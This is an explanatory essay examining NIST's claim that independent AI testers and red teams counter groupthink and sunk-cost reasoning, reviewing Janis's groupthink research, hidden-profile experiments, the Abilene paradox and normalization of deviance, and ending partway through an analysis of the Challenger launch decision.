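# Groupthink, sunk-cost reasoning and independent red-teaming in AI organizations

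## The claim that separate testers counter groupthink and sunk costs

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks and a Playbook of suggested actions. *Govern*, the part of the Playbook on how an organization assigns responsibility, discusses in item 2.1 organizations whose testers are independent of the developers and report through a risk department or directly to executives. NIST writes that this arrangement "may help counter implicit biases such as groupthink or sunk cost fallacy". NIST also expects it to strengthen risk management, so that others in the organization cannot easily bypass or ignore the work.

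Groupthink is the psychologist Irving Janis's term for poor group decisions that result when members put agreement ahead of critical appraisal. A sunk cost is money, time or effort that has been spent and can't be recovered, and the sunk-cost fallacy is treating it as a reason to continue. People use both ideas to explain why an organization goes ahead despite a warning.

Under item 4.1, on critical thinking and safety, NIST also recommends "effective challenge", a term from bank regulation for critical review by experts with enough authority and stature to get a design changed. It recommends red-teaming as well, in which a group is assigned to attack a plan, organization or system to find its weaknesses. NIST uses the term for adversarial testing of systems under stress by outside experts or independent staff. It says these measures are meant to "minimize workplace risks such as groupthink",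 and does not mention sunk costs again. Under the same item, NIST suggests that organizations protect insiders who report serious problems with an AI system. That protection matters most when the ordinary channels have failed, so NIST evidently does not assume that they always work.

### From training to a deployment decision

An AI model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. In training, developers run it on large amounts of data while an algorithm adjusts those values, until the output is good enough for the purpose. They train chatbots further on how to answer and what to refuse. Testing follows, although in practice it overlaps with training. Testers check whether the system does its job, where it goes wrong, and what a hostile user could get out of it. Developers address some faults with more training and others with filters or limits on who may use the system.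 Eventually somebody has to make the deployment decision, which is whether to release the system, restrict it, delay it or withdraw it.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) (RMF stands for Risk Management Framework) sorts the same work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping means working out what the system is for and whom it could hurt, which should give an organization enough information for a first go/no-go decision on building it. Measuring is mostly testing, both before deployment and regularly during operation. The deployment decision belongs to the fourth function, manage. The first item in NIST's *Manage* is to determine whether development or deployment should proceed, and NIST suggests weighing the system's risks against its benefits, with the test results among the inputs.

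Under item 2.3 of NIST's governance guidance, executive leadership is responsible for that decision. In a large company this usually means the chief executive or a committee of senior managers, who hear from the testers but also from those in charge of sales, legal risk and the product schedule.

The most informative tests require a finished model, so they take place after the developer has spent most of the training money. Testers therefore tend to report problems when sunk costs are highest, and often when the developer has already set a launch date.

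Some industries, including banking, divide responsibility for this whole path among three "lines of defence". The first line is the developers, who build the system and run their own tests on it. The second is risk management, a separate department that sets limits and checks the developers' work. The third is audit, which checks whether the other two did their jobs and commonly reports to the board of directors.

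A bank, for example, might build a model to score loan applications. The modellers test it and think it is ready. A validation team in the risk department then reruns the tests with self-employed applicants included, whom the modellers had left out. A year later, an auditor checks whether anyone answered the validators' objections. The testers in NIST's item 2.1 most resemble the validation team. NIST acknowledges that three separate lines may be impractical for smaller organizations, and it offers effective challenge as another way to build a culture in which people question decisions.

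Bank supervisors have carried this way of thinking over to newer AI systems. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, has written a framework for its examiners in which OCC (2026) lists internal audit and independent challenge as one of sixteen components. The more serious the consequences of a failure, the more independent validation a bank may need. (The document has "super intelligence" throughout where older US documents have "artificial intelligence", in line with an executive order of October 2026. The technology it covers is the same.)

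### Four premises

It takes an argument to get from "put the testers in another department" to "the organization makes better decisions", and NIST does not spell that argument out. It needs something like these four premises:

1. Groups that build AI systems suppress challenge. Members with doubts keep quiet, or their colleagues talk them out of it.
2. Past investment keeps flawed systems in use.
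3. Separate testers escape both pressures.
4. The testers' findings change decisions.

The first two claims are about the problem, and the last two are about the proposed remedy. Any of the four can be false while the others are true, and the loan model shows how.

The model's flaws may have come from ignorance rather than groupthink. The modellers may have argued with each other every day for a year and still produced a bad model because none of them thought to look at self-employed applicants. In that case, there was no challenge to suppress. A validation team would still be useful, since its members might think of the self-employed, but hiring one more modeller with a different background might bring the same benefit.

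The second premise can fail in a way that is hard to see from outside. Suppose the bank learns of the flaw and keeps the model running. The managers may be unwilling to write off what they spent on it. Or the old scoring method may have made even more mistakes and a replacement may be two years away, in which case keeping the flawed model is the right decision and has nothing to do with the money already spent. An observer who knows only that the bank kept the model after a warning cannot tell which explanation is correct. NIST does ask organizations to consider viable alternatives that do not use AI, and an observer would need to see that comparison to tell.

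The third premise depends heavily on what "independent" means, and NIST uses more than one standard. Item 2.1 of the Playbook calls for testers with their own reporting line. NIST's Core is less strict. It says regular assessments should involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, so an engineer from the next team over would qualify. The standard is stricter for red teams, whose internal members are supposed to be independent of the organization's "AI actors". NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) defines an AI actor as anyone who plays an active role in the life of an AI system, including those who deploy or operate it. Read literally, this rules out almost everyone in the company who works on AI, which is probably more than NIST intended.

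Even when testers have a separate boss, they still have the same employer as the developers, and possibly the same bonus scheme and shares. They also eat lunch with the people whose work they may have to fail. And testers are a group themselves, so even with separate reporting they can settle on a comfortable view of their own, for instance that a certain kind of fault is never serious.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise. Under NIST's procedure, a test result is one input to a decision. NIST lists four possible responses to a serious risk (mitigate it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it), so an executive who reads the validators' report, weighs it against the benefits and releases the model anyway may have followed the procedure fully and may also be right. A finding that fails to stop a release is not, by itself, evidence of groupthink or any other fault.

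A tester who spent nothing on a model may well judge it without regard to its cost, but the tester does not decide whether to release it. Executives decide, and they are often the people who approved the budget. Adding an unbiased tester does not make them less biased. The tester can still help if the executives lacked information and would act on it, but then the problem was not sunk-cost reasoning. The tester can also help if given some power over the outcome, such as a required signature. In that case, the power is what lets the tester counter the executives' bias, and independence only makes the tester more likely to use it well.

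The first premise, in its strong form, is also a reason to doubt the fourth. An organization that badly suppresses challenge has the greatest need for separate testers but is also the least likely to listen to them. If its developers have learned to keep quiet because managers punish bad news, those same managers will be reading the testers' report. The argument works best for an organization where the development team is too close to its product but the people above it are still willing to hear that something is wrong.

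Independent testing can still have value if part of the argument fails. If the first two premises are false, separate testers can still find faults that developers missed. But if the fourth is false, the system will be released unchanged however many faults they find. It is therefore odd that the Playbook covers this fourth premise least thoroughly. NIST wants challengers to have authority and stature, and in a list of questions about retiring old systems it asks whether the person who receives a complaint has "authority to modify, limit, or stop the use of the AI". The question is excellent, but NIST presents it only as one that organizations "can document" and does not recommend an answer.

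NIST's suggested actions under item 2.1 also include policies to counteract "market incentives that may hinder AI risk management efforts". A company may release a flawed system because a rival is about to release a better one, even if its staff show no groupthink or sunk-cost reasoning. Moving the testers to another department does not remove that competitive pressure.

### What stands behind the claim

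NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is a consensus document, developed over 18 months with more than 240 organizations from industry, universities, civil society and government. The framework and its Playbook are both voluntary, and organizations can use whichever Playbook suggestions suit them, so they break no NIST rule by letting developers test their own system.

NIST is also rewriting its 2023 framework. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as NIST notes above the framework's text. Item 2.1 mentions none of these. Item 3.1 is more likely to change, because it recommends that diverse teams inform decisions about risk. In the Core, NIST credits such teams with "more open sharing of ideas and assumptions", which is close to a second remedy for groupthink. The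 revision could therefore remove that remedy while keeping the one in item 2.1.

In August 2026 NIST still described its revision of the framework as in progress, and it plans to update the Playbook only after the framework. Meanwhile, it has kept building on the existing version, publishing a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile in April 2026. NIST appears not to have released the revised framework by late November 2026, and whether it did so in December is unconfirmed.

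NIST lists five references under item 2.1, none of which is a study of groupthink or of sunk costs. Three are about how banks should manage their models: the Canadian banking supervisor's guideline on model risk (2017), the US Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk (2011) and the OCC's handbook on it (2021). The other two are a Federal Trade Commission blog post on using AI and algorithms (2020) and a draft international standard with guidelines for AI applications. The seven references under item 4.1 are more varied. They include a textbook on machine learning, an article on whether companies live up to their stated culture and a software company's "maturity model" for AI ethics, but none is a study of groupthink.

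The claim may still be true. Bank supervisors have seen many models fail, and several of them independently want validators kept separate from modellers, which is some evidence for it. But their guidance only records what regulators ask for. Finding out whether a separate reporting line makes groups less likely to suppress doubts would require comparing groups with and without one, and NIST cites no such comparison. The references support little more than the hedged wording "may help counter".

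The framework's track record cannot yet fill the gap either. In *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), NIST left evaluation of the framework to its own future work, including how to measure whether AI systems become more trustworthy. It encouraged organizations to check periodically whether the framework had improved their ability to manage risk.

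## Groupthink: Janis's model and the attempts to test it

NIST argues for separate testers on the grounds that groups suppress challenge, a problem it calls groupthink. Janis, who taught at Yale, first published his theory of groupthink in 1971, expanded it in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) and revised it in 1982. He modeled the word on "doublethink" in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and wanted it to sound unpleasant. In everyday use, it often just means that a group agrees on something the speaker thinks is wrong.

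Janis defined groupthink more narrowly, as what happens in a close-knit group when "members' strivings for unanimity override their motivation to realistically appraise alternative courses of action". By that definition, a group that makes a terrible decision after an honest argument has not suffered from groupthink.

### From cohesion to a poor decision

*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) lays out Janis's causal chain before criticizing it. The chain begins with cohesion, meaning how much the members like one another and want to belong. Janis thought groupthink could not occur without cohesion, though he accepted that many close-knit groups argue freely.

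Structural faults and stress also push a cohesive group towards groupthink. The group may be cut off from outsiders, its leader may push a favourite option, it may lack a methodical procedure for comparing options, or its members may share the same background and ideology. Stress may come from an outside threat when members see little hope of a better solution than the leader's, or from a loss of confidence after a recent failure, a very hard task or a moral dilemma.

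Under these conditions, Janis argued, members start to care more about agreeing than about judging the options correctly. Nobody can observe that shift directly, so he listed eight symptoms of it:

1. Members believe that the group can't fail.
2. They take it for granted that the group is morally right.
3. They explain away warnings together.
4. They hold stereotyped views of opponents and outsiders.
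5. Members with doubts keep them to themselves (self-censorship).
6. Everyone believes that everyone else agrees.
7. Members put pressure on anyone who dissents.
8. Some members appoint themselves "mindguards" and shield the group from unwelcome information.

A group with these symptoms then decides badly. Its members consider few alternatives and don't think their objectives through. They stop examining the option they prefer and don't reconsider the ones they rejected. They search poorly for information, favour information that supports their choice, and don't plan for failure. The last step in Janis's model is a low probability of success, so a group can go through every earlier step and still succeed by luck.

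Most of Janis's remedies act on the early links in his model. Leaders should hold back their own preference and ask every member to voice doubts. The group should sometimes split into subgroups, and members should discuss the problem with trusted colleagues and report their reactions. Outside experts should attend meetings and challenge what they hear, and someone should play devil's advocate. After reaching a preliminary consensus, the group should hold a "second-chance" meeting to air remaining doubts. The separate testers that NIST recommends are most like Janis's outside experts, but his experts speak to the deciding group in person, while a tester might only send it a report.

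### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained and armed by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days and captured more than 1,100. President Kennedy and his advisers had inherited the plan from the previous administration and approved it after weeks of meetings. Janis reconstructed those meetings largely from what participants later wrote, and the case became his best-known example.

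In Janis's account of the Bay of Pigs invasion, all the antecedents of groupthink were present. The advisers were a new team, fresh from an election victory, who admired the president and each other. Kennedy let the CIA's planners dominate the discussion and answer each objection as it came up. Secrecy kept most of the government's Cuba specialists out of the discussion.

The symptoms of groupthink followed. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, opposed the invasion in memos to Kennedy but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for it. The president's brother Robert acted as what Janis called a mindguard when he took Schlesinger aside and told him that the president had made up his mind and that he should not push the matter further. The decision-making also had severe defects. The advisers took comfort in the idea that the exiles could escape to the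 Escambray Mountains if the landing failed, but apparently none of them checked a map closely enough to see that the mountains were about 80 miles away, across swamp and jungle.

Janis compared this with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when many of the same people advised the same president. This time Kennedy stayed away from some meetings, subgroups worked separately, and outside experts questioned the members. The advisers considered several responses before settling on a naval blockade. Janis considered this a good decision process. But the group was close-knit on both occasions, so the comparison suggests that the change in procedure improved the decision, and it gives little support for cohesion as a cause.

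Members of a group can come to share its view sincerely, or they can go along in public while disagreeing in private, which psychologists call compliance. Janis seems to have thought that groupthink worked mostly through sincere agreement. Clark McCauley, a psychologist who reanalysed Janis's cases in 1989, concluded that compliance was also at work at the Bay of Pigs and in the escalation of the Vietnam War. Schlesinger's memos are a clear sign of it. Sincerely convinced members need new information before they will change their minds, while members like Schlesinger already have objections and need a safe way to press them.

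McCauley also counted how many of eight possible antecedents each decision had, using a list slightly different from Janis's. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reports the totals. The Bay of Pigs had five, and so did the choice of a blockade in the missile crisis, Janis's model of a good process. The failure to defend Pearl Harbor in 1941, one of Janis's groupthink cases, had three, fewer than either of the decisions Janis considered sound. The number of antecedents therefore does not reliably distinguish groupthink decisions from sound ones.

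### Testing the links

Janis built his theory from these cases, so they can't serve as an independent test of it. In the first well-known experiment, Flowers (1977) gave teams of undergraduates the role of school administrators deciding what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order in the classroom. Half the teams consisted of people who knew each other and half of strangers. A trained leader either encouraged discussion or pressed for his or her own solution and a unanimous decision. Each member had some facts about the case that the others lacked, so an observer could count how many of these facts the team mentioned.

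Teams with an open leader proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether team members knew each other made no difference, and familiarity did not worsen the effect of a domineering leader, although Janis's theory predicts that it would. Flowers suggested dropping cohesion as a critical variable. Flowers measured the discussion but did not assess whether the final decisions were any good, which is an obvious gap in the experiment.

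Later experiments mostly support what Flowers found about leaders. Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies and found fairly consistent support for the claim that a leader who promotes a solution narrows the discussion. In one of these studies, run by Leana in 1985, students recommended the order in which a company should lay off six employees. Teams with directive leaders discussed fewer solutions and usually adopted the leader's, but their members privately agreed with it less than members of other teams did. The members were again complying, even though the leader had no real power over them. *Testing the groupthink model*, a later experiment, also found that groups whose leaders promoted a solution showed more symptoms, discussed fewer facts and decided faster. Groups made up of people with a conformist disposition did no worse than others.

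Aldag and Fuller object that this link is close to true by definition, because a discussion that the leader closes off will contain fewer alternatives. That is a fair criticism of the result about alternatives, but it applies less to the number of facts that members mentioned, since a leader can push a solution and still let people say what they know.

Janis's claim about cohesion did much worse in tests. In three studies in Esser's review, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of other groups, the opposite of what Janis expected. Perhaps people find it easier to contradict a friend than a stranger. A 1994 meta-analysis by Mullen and colleagues, which statistically pooled nine experiments, found no overall relation between cohesion and the quality of decisions. It did find hints that cohesion may do harm in large groups whose members are held together by liking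 one another rather than by commitment to the task.

The best evidence for Janis's model came from Turner and colleagues in 1992. They told some groups that their performance would be videotaped and that, if it was poor, trainers would show the tape in classes. Groups that were both cohesive and under this threat made poor decisions, as Janis predicted. When the experimenters gave such groups an excuse for failing in advance, their decisions improved, which fits his view that groupthink is a way of coping with stress. But groups with neither cohesion nor threat decided just as badly, which his theory does not explain. Turner and colleagues also thought that most earlier experiments had failed to create real cohesion, because the members never came to see themselves as a group. They may well be right, since a few students who spend an afternoon together are very different from a cabinet or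 a team that has spent two years building a product.

Some evidence also supports methodical procedures. Callaway and Esser (1984), in *Groupthink*, varied cohesion and decision procedures together and at first found no effect. When they regrouped the teams by how cohesive the members said they felt, highly cohesive teams without a proper procedure disagreed least and made the worst decisions. This is weak evidence, because regrouping data after a null result makes it easier to find a pattern that is due to chance. In an experiment by Kameda and Sugimori, groups that had to be unanimous made worse decisions than groups that could decide by majority.

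#### Going back to the historical cases

Philip Tetlock and four colleagues returned to real decisions in 1992. They took Janis's seven original cases and added three that he had suggested as candidates: the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the rescue of the crew of the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, and the failed attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran in 1980. For each case, they took the viewpoint of writers who had published accounts of it and sorted a fixed set of statements about group behaviour by how well each described the group. This method, called a Q sort, turns a historical narrative into a pattern of scores. They compared each pattern with the one that a perfect example of groupthink would produce, and with patterns for careful decision-making and other kinds of failure.

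The results matched Janis's classification of all seven original cases. Appeasement also fitted groupthink, and the two rescues did not. Tetlock and colleagues then estimated the strength of each link in Janis's model. The links were strong from structural and procedural faults to agreement-seeking, from agreement-seeking to the symptoms, and from the symptoms to the defects. The links from cohesion and from a stressful situation were weak. Tetlock and colleagues proposed a simpler theory that left out both cohesion and stress.

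This is the most careful study of the historical cases, but it relies on accounts by historians who already knew how each case ended, and some of them may have read Janis. Ten cases are also very few for estimating the strength of so many links.

*Antecedents of groupthink* (1996) used a broader sample of 19 Cold War crises, which Janis had helped to analyse earlier. It links five conditions to errors in handling information: biased leadership, a lack of methodical procedure, overestimation of the group, closed-mindedness and pressure towards uniformity. Cohesion is not among them. The last three are the categories Janis used to group the symptoms of groupthink, so they explain less about its causes.

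Insulation is the part of Janis's model that matters most for NIST's proposal, because separate testers are a way to bring in outside judgement. Researchers have hardly tested it, and Esser found only one laboratory study, by Moorhead and Montanari in 1986. Insulated groups in that study considered fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions, as Janis predicted, but they also felt less invulnerable and consulted experts more often. McCauley's comparison supports Janis more clearly, though it covers only eight decisions. The best predictors of groupthink in those cases were insulation, a leader who promotes a solution, and members with similar backgrounds.

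Reviewers have drawn very different conclusions. Aldag and Fuller found little support for the full theory. They noted that nobody had tested all of it and that no study's results were entirely consistent with it, and they proposed a more general model of group problem-solving to replace it. Five years later, Esser thought it was too early to judge the theory and valued it mainly for the research it had prompted. *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, the introduction to a journal issue published the same year as Esser's review, notes that contributors with the full range of opinions all relied on the same evidence.

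In *So Right It's Wrong* (2005), the social psychologist Robert Baron accepted that the symptoms were real but argued that they occur far more widely than Janis's theory allows. People censor themselves, overestimate agreement and look down on outsiders in ordinary groups that face no crisis and are not especially close. Baron thought much weaker conditions were enough: members identify with the group, a prevailing view has become visible, and members are unsure of their own ability to judge the matter. Flowers had already suspected as much in 1977. Baron's account would explain why experimenters had trouble showing an effect of cohesion, since their comparison groups would have had the symptoms too.

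If Baron is right, developers of AI systems very probably censor themselves to some degree, including those whose systems turn out fine. The symptoms of groupthink alone therefore can't explain why one team ignores a warning and another doesn't.

### What everyone knows and what only one person knows

Separate research has found that groups can fail to use their members' knowledge even when nobody is afraid to speak. In the standard test, the hidden-profile task, the experimenter divides information among the members so that the best option looks inferior to each of them, and they can identify it only by combining what they know.

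*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduces the idea with an example whose numbers can be applied to the bank's loan model. Suppose three managers must decide whether to launch the model or wait. There are four good reasons to launch (L1 to L4) and seven equally good reasons to wait (W1 to W7).

| Manager | Reasons to launch | Reasons to wait | Prefers |
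|---|---|---|---|
| Head of modelling | L1, L2, L3, L4 | W1, W2, W3 | Launch |
| Lawyer | L1, L2, L3, L4 | W1, W4, W5 | Launch |
| Branch director | L1, L2, L3, L4 | W1, W6, W7 | Launch |
| All three together | 4 | 7 | Wait |

Each manager knows four reasons to launch and three to wait, so each arrives in favour of launching. They would vote unanimously for the wrong option, and giving more weight to the more confident managers would not help. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* makes the same point with three jurors who all know the same two incriminating facts and each know a different exonerating one. Each would vote guilty, although the full evidence favours acquittal by three facts to two.

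The managers could solve the problem by telling each other everything they know, but a fact that only one of them knows is less likely to come up than a fact they all know. Suppose that each manager has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact he or she knows, independently of the others. A reason that only the lawyer knows then has a 30% chance of coming up. A reason that all three know has a chance of 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, because it stays out of the discussion only if all three leave it out. On average, the managers will raise 2.6 of the four reasons to launch but only 2.5 of the seven reasons to wait. They will also repeat the shared reasons more, so the reasons to launch will get an average of 3.6 mentions and the reasons to wait will get 2.7.

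This calculation assumes no wish to agree, no pressure and no self-censorship. Stasser and Titus expected a second bias because people tend to recall and argue for whatever supports the option they already prefer. Repetition may add a third bias. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes part of the failure to people's inability to discount repeated arguments.

Stasser and Titus tested this with students who met in groups of four to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight positive, four neutral and four negative attributes. Candidates B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative ones, so A was the best candidate when all the information was considered. In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all four of A's negative attributes but only two of the eight positive ones, and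 no two members read the same positive ones. The experimenters told all participants that other members of their group might have information they lacked.

When every member had read all the information, 83% of the 18 groups chose A, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups in which the information was divided among members. Discussion made the result slightly worse, and in the version that favoured B, the share of students who preferred B rose from 61% before they talked to 75% afterwards. Stasser and Titus had hoped that groups initially split between B and C would discuss the candidates more thoroughly and discover A's merits, but these groups did no better. The seven groups that chose A despite the divided information each happened to have at least two members who favoured A from the start. Across all conditions, 52 of the 56 groups chose a candidate who had begun with at least as much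 support as any other.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, their main result was that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was divided among members than when every member had all of it. No link in Janis's model has support this large and consistent.

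The hidden-profile task is artificial in that experimenters choose unshared facts that favor a different option from the shared ones, and nobody knows how often that happens in a real company. When both kinds of facts favor the same option, a group can ignore the unshared ones and still choose well. But an organization that divides technical work among specialists creates some of the conditions for a hidden profile, since each specialist will know things about a system that no one else in the room does.

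Discussing unshared facts can improve a group's decision but doesn't guarantee a good one. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about what everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. However, people who have already formed a preference tend to discount new facts that count against it, and later experiments suggest that close to half of groups would choose wrongly even if their members shared every fact.

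Hidden profiles also complicate the link between cohesion and groupthink. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups of three to identify the culprit in a crime. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. When each member had some clues the others lacked, groups containing people who knew each other did better, because they pooled their information while the strangers merely added up their opinions. If the same holds in companies, breaking up a close-knit team to prevent groupthink could make it worse at using what its members know.

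### How to recognize groupthink in an organization

Suppose that the bank's loan model turns out to be badly flawed after launch, and an investigator wants to know whether groupthink was to blame. Janis wrote in 1989 that an investigator should find practically all of the eight symptoms, together with the antecedents and the resulting defects. Esser considers this standard too strict because some symptoms won't apply to every case. For example, a group without an enemy has nobody to stereotype. He would look at the overall pattern instead.

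Some symptoms are worth more than others, whichever standard one prefers. Aldag and Fuller note that confidence in a decision and pressure to reach consensus are common in groups of all kinds and can be useful. Self-censorship and mindguards are more specific to groupthink. Putting this together with the experiments on leadership, the most telling observations at the bank would be these:

- Members of the deciding group had doubts before the launch, recorded in messages, drafts or private conversations, and did not raise them when the group met.
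- They kept quiet because they wanted to preserve agreement or believed that everyone else agreed.
- Someone kept a critical test result or a critic away from the group.
- The head of the group announced a preference early, and the search for alternatives stopped there.
- Nobody went back to the rejected options or planned for the model's failure.
- The same group, or a similar one, did less of this when it decided well.

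The second observation is the hardest to make. A manager who stays silent for fear of losing a bonus looks exactly like one who stays silent to preserve harmony, but Janis's definition covers only the latter. It also excludes managers who heard the objection, discussed it and rejected it. If no manager had any doubts, the investigator has to work out whether they became certain by talking to each other or never had the relevant information.

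Questionnaires are of limited help. Esser reports on the Groupthink Index, a commercial questionnaire with five questions for each of the eight symptoms. Its overall reliability, or how consistently people answer questions meant to measure the same thing, was 0.70, which researchers usually regard as just acceptable. Reliability for individual symptoms ranged from 0.02 to 0.46. At the low end, answers to the five questions were almost unrelated. Part of the problem is that the questionnaire asks people about their colleagues, and they can't see their colleagues censor themselves. Esser suggests asking all members what they thought and held back, then adding up the answers.

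A bad outcome is very weak evidence of groupthink, because good decisions sometimes fail through bad luck and groups can decide badly for many other reasons. Knowing the outcome also distorts the search for causes. Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who learn that a group failed then infer that it worked badly. Witnesses have the same bias when they recall their own doubts, so a message written before the launch is much better evidence than an interview after it.

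Another problem with looking only at failures is that there is nothing to compare them with. Suppose an investigator finds self-censorship in eight out of ten failed launches. If it also occurred in eight out of ten successful launches, the finding is no evidence that self-censorship caused the failures. Aldag and Fuller conclude that a theory built on fiascoes can't identify what causes them.

In 1987, Herek, Janis and Huth scored the same 19 Cold War crises and found that decisions with more of the seven defects tended to turn out worse for American interests. But this finding concerns only the last step in Janis's model, from defects to poor outcomes, and a group can have those defects without striving for agreement.

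Researchers disagree about whether groupthink shaped the decision to attempt a rescue of the hostages in Iran. Helicopters broke down, the commander called off the mission, and eight American servicemen died in a collision during the withdrawal. In a 1984 case study, Smith found all eight symptoms of groupthink in the decision to launch the mission. Tetlock and colleagues made a more systematic comparison and concluded that the decision did not fit the groupthink pattern. Esser finds their analysis more persuasive because Smith's was more casual and left out both the antecedents and the defects in Janis's model.

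## Other reasons why warnings fail to change decisions

People in an organization can ignore a warning even if they don't care much about agreeing with each other. They may be afraid to speak, or wrong about what their colleagues think. They may have grown used to the fault, or never have heard of it. Or they may know the risk and accept it for the money. From outside, all of these look like groupthink because somebody saw the problem and the organization went ahead anyway, but they differ in what the people inside believed and knew.

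### Five rival explanations

Suppose the bank's loan model misjudges self-employed applicants. A modeller who knows this may not tell her manager because she expects to lose her bonus or her job if she does. Researchers call the opposite condition psychological safety. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a condition in which people raise concerns and admit mistakes without fear of retaliation or social sanction. If fear is the cause, staff will probably discuss the flaw freely among themselves but go quiet when a manager walks in. An anonymous reporting line should produce many warnings from them, but few from people who have sincerely come to agree with the group.

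In the Abilene paradox, everyone privately opposes a decision but thinks the others want it. The management scholar Jerry Harvey named it in 1974 after a story about a family in Coleman, Texas, who drive about 50 miles through the heat to a bad dinner in Abilene, then discover back home that none of them wanted to go. The father-in-law had proposed the trip only because he thought the others might be bored. At the bank, every manager would prefer to delay the model but would openly vote to launch it, so a secret ballot would stop the launch.

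Vincent Bagire reported a similar case in 2010 from a Ugandan business school, where the staff association had voted to support a lawsuit against the education ministry. Most of the 68 employees he interviewed said they had never considered the lawsuit a solution but thought that others strongly supported it. He interviewed them after the vote, though, so some may have been disowning a decision they had supported at the time.

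Normalization of deviance is the gradual acceptance of a departure from a safety norm because no disaster has followed so far. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Suppose the bank's rules allow the model to wrongly reject at most 5% of applicants in any group. The first version wrongly rejects 6% of the self-employed, the managers approve it as a small exception, and nobody complains. They approve the next version at 8% and cite the first approval as a precedent. By the third version, they treat 8% as normal. A hotline or a secret ballot would not reveal the problem, because nobody is hiding a doubt. The evidence is in the files, which show a series of approvals, each justified by the one before.

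Vaughan also wrote about structural secrecy, in which division of labour and reporting lines keep safety information from reaching deciders, without deliberate concealment. The bank's validators may describe the flaw on page 40 of a report, while the launch committee reads a two-page summary. This resembles the hidden-profile experiments, except that the people with the missing facts are not in the room. Deciders who learn of the warning later would probably be surprised.

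Finally, managers may understand the flaw and launch anyway because they expect to earn more than complaints and fines will cost them. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, a summary of her findings for people who fight wildfires, calls such managers "amorally calculating managers". Accepting a risk isn't always amoral, and NIST lists it among the ways an organization can respond to risk. But if managers launch for this reason, better information won't change their decision, though a larger fine might.

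### The night before the Challenger launch

The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 is the best case for comparing these explanations, because witnesses testified at length and researchers have interpreted the record in opposite ways. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, which Morton Thiokol built in Utah under a contract with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama.

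The Presidential Commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that since 1982 NASA had classed the O-rings as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after finding damage to the second O-ring in one joint, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, waived it six times in a row.

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site in Florida to fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit overnight. Thiokol's engineers worried that cold O-rings would seal too slowly. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared using a cold O-ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. That evening, 34 people at three sites joined a teleconference, where Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Bob Lund, recommended that NASA not launch with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C),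 their lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

NASA's managers attacked the reasoning. Somebody pointed out that hot gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that far more had got past at 53°F, but said he couldn't quantify his concern when asked. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" at the recommendation, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. At some point that evening, Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it.

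Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch again, with photographs and a sketch of the joint, until they saw that they weren't persuading anyone. The senior vice president, Jerry Mason, said that a management decision was necessary and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision, and one of them, Joe Kilminster, read NASA a new recommendation to launch. Mulloy's boss, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody answered.

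Later that night, Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, to warn him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas, but he did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich, his superior at headquarters and the launch director did not know that Thiokol had objected. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the temperature at liftoff was 36°F. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, and all seven people aboard died.

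### The groupthink reading and Vaughan's reading

*Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* lists three publications from 1988 to 1991 that applied Janis's theory to the launch. In the last of them, Moorhead, Ference and Neck (1991) found the symptoms of groupthink he described in the events of that evening. They also added time pressure and leadership style to his model, as conditions that affect whether a group's characteristics lead to those symptoms.

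Groupthink seems at first to fit the Challenger launch decision. Hardy's remark that he was "appalled" put pressure on dissenters, the silence after Reinartz's question made the group look unanimous, and Mulloy's phone call resembled what a mindguard does. *Looking Back at the Challenger Disaster*, in Discover, mentions two more parallels that social scientists drew: NASA's staff had never lost a crew in flight and were overconfident, and Thiokol's engineers were outsiders whom NASA stereotyped. The last parallel is weak, since Hardy refused to overrule the outsiders.

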